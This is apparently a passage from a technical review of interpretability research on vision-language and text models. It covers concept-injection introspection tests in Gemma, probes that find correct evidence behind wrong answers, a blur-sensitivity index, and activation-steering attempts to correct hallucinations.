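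Gemma's success depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The standard prompt stated that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without that sentence, the success rate fell from 34.7% to 10.0%, and the model listed the injected concept as something it saw in 65% of trials instead of 23%. When it had to report the injection before naming what it saw, it never succeeded. An introduction adapted from Lindsey's also reduced the success rate to zero.

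Showing an object unrelated to the injected concept hurt performance almost as much. Detection fell to 15.3% and complete success to 2.7%, or 4 of 150 trials. Photographs gave a similar result. When the concept was injected four layers earlier, detection stayed at about 45%, but Gemma correctly named both the object and the injected concept in only 9% of trials.

The opposite error also occurred. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictured objects. The reported thoughts were associations, such as "temptation" for an apple.

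### Concepts placed in the image tokens

The researchers then injected concepts into the visual part of the input, using directions computed from AI-generated pictures of each object. The table gives Gemma's reports for a grey image. A success again means Gemma named the concept and described it as a thought, not as something seen.

| Where the concept enters | Strength α | Reported as seen | Injection reported | Success |
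|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply tokens, layer 37 | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% | 34.7% |
| Image tokens, layer 5 | 0.4 | 62.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision network, layer 26 | 1.0 | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random direction, image tokens, layer 21 | 0.8 | 0% | 46.0% | – |

Gemma often reported an injection when given random directions at the image tokens, so it can detect a disturbance there. But when the disturbance resembled an object, it reported seeing the object. For injections into the vision network, this is hardly a failure of self-monitoring, because the language model receives only the vision network's output. If that output resembles the output for a real pizza, nothing else in the network could reveal the difference. This explanation applies less well to injections at layer 21, because the earlier layers had processed the unaltered image and their results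 were still available.

The same injections changed ordinary captions. For each of 108 photographs, the researchers picked an absent object and asked the model for a one-sentence description, using a prompt that didn't mention thoughts. Without injection, no caption named the object. Injecting it at the reply tokens put it into 5% of captions at α = 0.2 and 42% at 0.4, and injecting it at the image tokens in layer 21 put it into 87%. But when the model was asked whether the object was in the image, injection raised "yes" answers only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and unrelated or random directions had a similar effect. This fits Wang and Lai's finding that many of the objects a model wrongly puts in a caption can be detected with a direct question.

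### When the image interferes

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the image partway through the network to find out where a visible object suppresses reports of a thought. They first ran Gemma on a grey image and saved the hidden states of all 256 image tokens. Then they ran it on a picture of an object, with an unrelated concept injected at the reply tokens, and overwrote the image tokens with the saved states from layer k onwards. Information from the real picture could therefore reach the text tokens only in the layers before k.

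With k at 5 or 15, the success rate returned to about 33%, nearly the same as for a grey image. With k at 25 or later, it stayed below 3%, and Gemma reported the injected concept as seen in 69% to 77% of trials. The information that suppresses the report must therefore reach the text tokens between layers 15 and 25, so replacing the image later doesn't remove it. The researchers suggest that the early layers establish that there is something to see and the injection then supplies what it is, but they didn't measure such a state directly.

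They also asked whether a missing report means that the concept is unavailable to the model. They injected half of the concepts, one at a time, under the standard prompt and recorded the hidden state at layer 45 just before the model answered "yes" or "no". They computed a reporting direction by subtracting the average state in trials that leaned towards "no" from the average in trials that leaned towards "yes". They then added this direction while the model answered in trials with the other half of the concepts.

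When the prompt asked about the injection first, the reporting direction raised "yes" answers from 0% to 80% and successes from 0% to 38.7%, with one false alarm in 12 trials. The concept had evidently been available to the model already. Under the prompt adapted from Lindsey, the direction raised "yes" answers to 39% but successes to only 2.7%, and Gemma still listed the concept as seen in about half of the trials. The researchers therefore distinguish cases where the model does not report an available concept from cases where it assigns the concept to the wrong source.

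The recovered reports are weaker evidence of self-monitoring than they appear. Under the standard prompt, the same direction produced false alarms in 83% of trials with no injected concept, so it can cause a "yes" by itself. Once the model has written "yes", it must name some thought, and the concept is still being injected. The direction could therefore cause the "yes" while the injected concept determines which word follows, much as Lederman and Mahowald's account predicts.

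### Whether natural hallucinations take the same route

The caption experiment shows that an active concept can enter a description as though it came from the image, but not how often this happens without an experimenter's intervention. Some natural hallucinations may pass through the image tokens, since Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues removed most of LLaVA's hallucinated objects by editing those tokens. But a mirage can't begin in the image tokens when the model has no image, and an object that a model infers from its own earlier words may first appear in the text tokens.

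An injection is also more abrupt than anything a network normally produces. At layer 37 of Gemma, α = 0.2 adds a vector about 2.5 times as long as the average difference made there by asking the model to talk about a concept. Gemma usually failed to detect injections half that size, which were still slightly longer than this natural difference. An injected pizza concept is also unrelated to the input, whereas a microwave that a model invents in a kitchen fits the scene. A mechanism that detects anomalies could therefore detect the injected concept but miss the invented object.

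Instructions are a gentler way to produce internal content. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues told Gemma to write a fixed sentence about a picture while imagining another object. For at least 95% of concepts, the hidden states in the later layers moved more towards the object than when the researchers told Gemma not to think about it. They didn't test whether Gemma would then report the imagined object as seen. Even a correct report could come from rereading the prompt, which names the object.

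Tests on a model's natural answers have a similar weakness. In an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model then had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strong each competing answer was in its hidden states. This is close to judging whether it relies on memory or on the prompt. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the remembered answer and 54% for the supplied one. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained a probe on only the initial representations of the two names "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them, and it scored 50% and 55% respectively. The model may have based its predictions on the names alone, perhaps on how common they are, rather than on the hidden states it was supposed to report.

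## Information a network encodes but does not use

In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' experiments, Gemma sometimes failed to report an injected concept that was still available in its hidden states. Similarly, without any injection, a probe can sometimes read the correct answer, or a sign of an error, from a network that writes something false.

### Why a readable signal may have no effect

A probe can give weight to any number in a hidden state, but the output depends only on the numbers that later layers and the output layer respond to. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, a and b, and a VLM's score for "red" minus its score for "green" is

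4a + 0.01b.

If b is positive whenever the traffic light in the image is red, a probe can read the colour from b perfectly. But with a = −0.5 and b = 3, the difference is −1.97 and the model answers "green". Steering b above 200 would still change the answer, so success with very strong steering doesn't show that the network normally relies on b.

To test whether a signal affects the output, researchers intervene in the network. If modest steering along the signal's direction changes the output as predicted and steering along random directions doesn't, the network can respond to the signal. Ablation removes the direction, and a changed output suggests that the network was using it or something that overlaps with it. An unchanged output is harder to interpret because the network may carry the same information elsewhere. Patching replaces hidden states in one run with those from another, for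 example the same street scene with a green light. The network produces these states naturally, but they also carry every other difference between the two runs. With all three methods, finding no effect applies only to the layers, tokens and strengths tested.

### Correct evidence behind wrong answers

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often VLMs answer wrongly even though their image tokens contain the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in about 6,000 photographs. If a traffic light is red and the model answers "green", their probe looks for "red" in the image tokens that cover the light. It applies the logit lens to each token at every layer and computes the share of competing colour words that rank below "red". A logistic regression then combines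 the average scores from all the layers. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and both probes must be positive.

The image tokens come before the question, so the colour evidence in them can't be a by-product of the model's answer. The best combination of probes had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. The researchers estimated that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

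These figures would be exact only if the probe never made mistakes. To allow for mistakes, the researchers altered each image in two ways. They weakened the evidence by adding noise to the object, and strengthened it by blurring everything around the object. If μ is the true share of errors with the evidence present, their bounds are

1 − (1 − D)/N ≤ μ ≤ D/H,

where D is the share of errors in which the probe detects the evidence, N is the share in which it detects nothing after the object is degraded, and H is the share in which it detects the evidence after highlighting.

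Suppose the probe detects the evidence in D = 70% of errors, and let μ be the share of errors that actually have the evidence. If the probe detects nothing in at least N = 80% of the cases that lack the evidence, then 0.8 × (1 − μ) can't exceed the 30% of errors without a detection. At most 37.5% of errors lack the evidence, so μ is at least 62.5%. If the probe detects the evidence in at least H = 90% of the cases that have it, then 0.9 × μ can't exceed 70%, so μ is at most 77.8%. With the real data, the lower bounds on μ were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

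The lower bound assumes that the probe is at least as likely to return a negative result when the evidence is truly missing as when the researchers have added noise. One reason to expect this is that moderate noise leaves some evidence in place, which the probe will still detect in some of the noisy images. But the assumption can fail, for example with a photograph of a red bicycle whose rider wears a red jacket. Even if the image tokens contain nothing about the bicycle's colour, the probe may detect "red" because the jacket lies inside the bicycle's bounding box. Noise over the whole box also hides the jacket, so the noisy images would understate how often such false alarms occur.

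If the probe reported evidence in all the cases that had it and in 60% of those that didn't, a detection rate of 70% would mean that only 25% of errors had the evidence, far below the supposed minimum of 62.5%. Running the probe on the wrong answer too would be a useful check. If it finds "green" as often as "red", the image tokens are ambiguous and the model has not simply failed to use a clear answer.

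The labels also add some doubt. To simplify the dataset, the researchers merged "octagonal" into "triangular" and "beige" into "white", so calling an octagonal sign "round" counts as an error but calling it "triangular" does not.

An intervention supports the diagnosis without relying on the bounds. At every layer and head, the researchers multiplied the attention weight on the object's image tokens by about 7.4, then rescaled the attention to sum to 1. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected the evidence and 12% of the others. The probe therefore partly predicts which errors can be fixed by increasing attention to the object. But some corrections seem to happen for other reasons, since the intervention also fixed errors in which the probe had not detected the evidence. About three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. The intervention also made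 4.7% of the correct answers wrong, and it required someone to mark the object first.

### Attention to the right region

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by measuring attention. It used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer, such as a line on a receipt. In the deeper layers of several VLMs, the marked patches received more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. In one example, a model attended to the right part of a picture of a Logitech product but answered "nano receiver", a phrase that wasn't there. The researchers suggest that "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in training data.

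This result is an average, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong answers occurred with attention in the right place. It also covers only where the model attends, and a model can attend to a blurred price on a receipt without extracting the digits.

To make more use of this attention, the researchers chose the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked regions in a small sample. They averaged the attention from those layers, smoothed the resulting map and darkened the areas of the picture that received less attention. Across eight models and four datasets, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. The largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6%, was for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. But the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL because of memory problems, so their gains don't show that they had found the evidence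 themselves. The four Qwen and Gemma models, which used attention from their own families, gained 5.5 points on average.

Darkening the picture may produce these gains by helping the model use evidence it had already extracted, or by helping the vision network extract more. Veikherman and colleagues' intervention separates these possibilities better because it leaves the picture unchanged.

### Answers that barely change when the region is blurred

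Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured the opposite problem, in which changing the relevant part of the image hardly affects the output. Zhang blurred the region that each question asks about and computed the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI):

VSI = Σ P log(P/Q),

where P is the probability of each possible next token with the original image, Q is its probability with the blurred one, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the blur lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.95 and "no" takes up the difference, the VSI is about 0.02. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the VSI is 0.08. Zhang counts values below 0.05 as insensitive. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the questions fell below this line.

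Some of these were confident errors. Zhang gives six examples that three models all answered wrongly with confidence above 0.99 and a VSI below 0.01. A detector based on confidence would rate such answers as safe.

Zhang argues that the vision network encodes blur but the language model doesn't use that information. On 83 insensitive questions, a linear probe on each model's own vision network distinguished blurred images from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the model's most likely token changed in 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of at least 66 percentage points. But random guessing would score 50%, so most of this gap would remain even if the vision network encoded nothing about blur. Zhang selected the questions because Qwen3-VL's output hardly changed on them, so a low rate of change is unsurprising, at least for that model.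 A probe can also detect blur without detecting anything about the answer.

A model can be insensitive to blurring in one region of an image and still use the image. When Zhang blurred the whole image for Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of insensitive answers fell from about 42% to 6%. With only one region blurred, the model may still recognise the object or infer it from its surroundings, as people infer an oven in a kitchen, so most of the insensitive answers can be correct. On POPE, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions and on none of the most sensitive fifth. On another benchmark, MMVP, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% for the least sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive.

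As an error detector, VSI typically had an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.60 on these benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a version that blurs the whole image reached 0.85 on just 34 mathematics questions and 0.87 on just 46 science questions. The same version scored 0.29 for LLaVA-1.5 on mathematics.

### Failed corrections in text models

Researchers studying text models have more often looked for a sign of error than for the missing answer. If a probe finds such a sign, moving the hidden states away from it might seem a natural way to correct the answer.

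Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether steering could correct wrong answers in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers to 500 trivia questions, then added it at the best layer, just before the answer began. They tried six strengths, three in each direction, and corrected none of the wrong answers in any model.

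A result of exactly zero is hard to interpret. The study has no positive control, such as using the same code to steer a model into refusing, so the intervention may not have worked. The smaller models also answered only 10% to 21% of the questions correctly, and steering cannot supply a fact that a model never learned. The signal was weak, with AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. In the paper's table, the probability of the answer was a better detector by 0.02 to 0.10 in the five largest models, but the abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157.

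In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons, the units inside a feed-forward layer, in three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained to detect hallucination in answers from four medical datasets reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, and 500 randomly chosen neurons did almost as well as the best selection. Changing the neurons most associated with hallucination shifted the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.0002 to 0.0096) includes zero. None of the 16 comparisons between targeted and control interventions was significant, though some involved fewer than 50 hallucinations and had little chance of detecting an effect.

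Much of this readable signal may have reflected the difficulty of each dataset rather than errors in individual answers. Meditron-7B, for example, hallucinated on 74% of the questions in one dataset and under 5% in another. The paper's counts imply that a score based only on the dataset's name would have an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, almost as high as the probes' 0.80 and 0.77. When the researchers trained and tested on a single dataset, the probes for these two models scored only 0.58 to 0.61 on the two largest datasets. A direction that separates easy datasets from hard ones would be a poor tool for correcting answers. Llama is a better test because its probe reached 0.79 and 0.86 on the same two datasets, and targeted steering did not work on Llama either.

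### Connecting a probe directly to the output

Ruscio and Thompson (2026) offer a general explanation for such failures in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*. They argue that models detect uncertainty reliably but encode it in directions that have little effect on the output layer, like b in the traffic-light example. They found that hidden states for factual questions were clearly separated from those for impossible ones, such as questions with false premises.

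To test the missing connection, researchers added one. They used a linear probe to estimate the probability that a question was uncertain, multiplied this probability by a constant, and added the result to the score of a token such as "unsure". The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0% to 99.75% in Qwen 2.5 3B.

The experiment shows that the probe's signal is strong enough to control refusals, but not that it separates right answers from wrong ones. The test questions came from TruthfulQA and a set about obscure subjects, on which the models are right 20% to 30% of the time, so a model that refuses all of them also withholds the correct answers it would have given. The baseline refusal rate of zero is unsurprising because these were base models without the chat training that teaches refusals.

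The evidence that the uncertainty direction is only weakly connected to the output is also mixed. In late layers, a small push along this direction affected the output about as much as a small push in a random direction, so the output layer isn't unusually insensitive to uncertainty. Larger pushes in late layers changed Llama's most likely token in 66% of cases, compared with 43% for random directions, but the figures for Qwen were 16% and 15%. Steering factual questions towards "uncertain" changed nearly all of Llama's outputs, but 55% of them fell into repetitive loops, so this kind of steering is not a way to get a sensible expression of doubt.

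### What separates successes from failures

The strongest test of whether steering can correct errors is Liu (2026), *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. It examines errors that Llama-3.1-8B makes on medical exam questions it usually gets right. Liu sampled ten answers per question, each with written reasoning, and labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten were correct. The model can evidently answer these questions correctly, so if steering fails to correct the errors, a lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

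A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the larger class. Liu then tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 test questions, as well as several other methods:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Steering matched to the type of error | −0.2 |
| The same at three layers | +0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
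| Steering along the direction shared by all error types | −12.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Removing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| A small neural network trained to edit the hidden state | +2.8 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | +7.4 |

In the settings that Liu examined more closely, the steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but it corrected no more answers than it made wrong. The same code successfully steered the model towards refusals.

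According to Liu, the overthinking direction overlaps with the computation that produces correct answers, so changing one disturbs the other. The damage from removing the direction fits this explanation. Liu also measured how much of each direction is distinct from a general difference between right and wrong answers. The share was 0.999 for refusal and at most 0.21 for overthinking, and Liu proposes that a high share might predict successful steering. But a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would also score close to 1, and steering along it would not be useful. The measure therefore can't identify directions that work, though it may help identify ones that are risky to change.

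The type of change matters at least as much. Many of the clearest successes make a model decline to answer or leave something out. Ferrando and colleagues produced refusals by boosting a feature for unknown names, and Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues removed most hallucinated objects from captions. O'Neill and colleagues steered a model away from unsupported content, although this made its summaries repetitive. One fixed direction can be enough for such changes because the same change suits every case. But correcting wrong dates requires a different date for each question, and a fixed vector doesn't contain any of them. At most, it can make the network rely more on an answer it already has.

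This would explain why steering works better when the right answer is available. Simhi and colleagues' steering helped much more when the model knew the answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that a model avoids when the question is rephrased from questions it never answers correctly, and reports a consistent difference in how the two respond to mitigation. *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, by Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, reports another such success with MedGemma-27B, a medical model that invents justifications for a user's wrong hint. Steering adapted to clusters of similar cases mitigated 29.2% of these failures, compared with 21.9% for one global direction.

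Available knowledge isn't sufficient, though, as Liu's overthinking errors show. The interventions that raised accuracy there could respond to the individual question, since the trained network computes a different edit for each hidden state and a majority vote draws on ten separate attempts. Veikherman and colleagues' boost to attention has the same advantage, because it lets through more information from the particular object. But the evidence for the trained network is thin, because it corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong.

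Training can also teach a model to respond to a signal, but only if the signal distinguishes the right cases. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training transferred poorly to errors that resemble recall. Liu's probe was similarly limited when used to withhold doubtful answers. Its AUROC was 0.610 on the test questions, and keeping only the 60% of answers it rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Asking the model for its confidence gave a slightly better AUROC of 0.635, but asking lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points.
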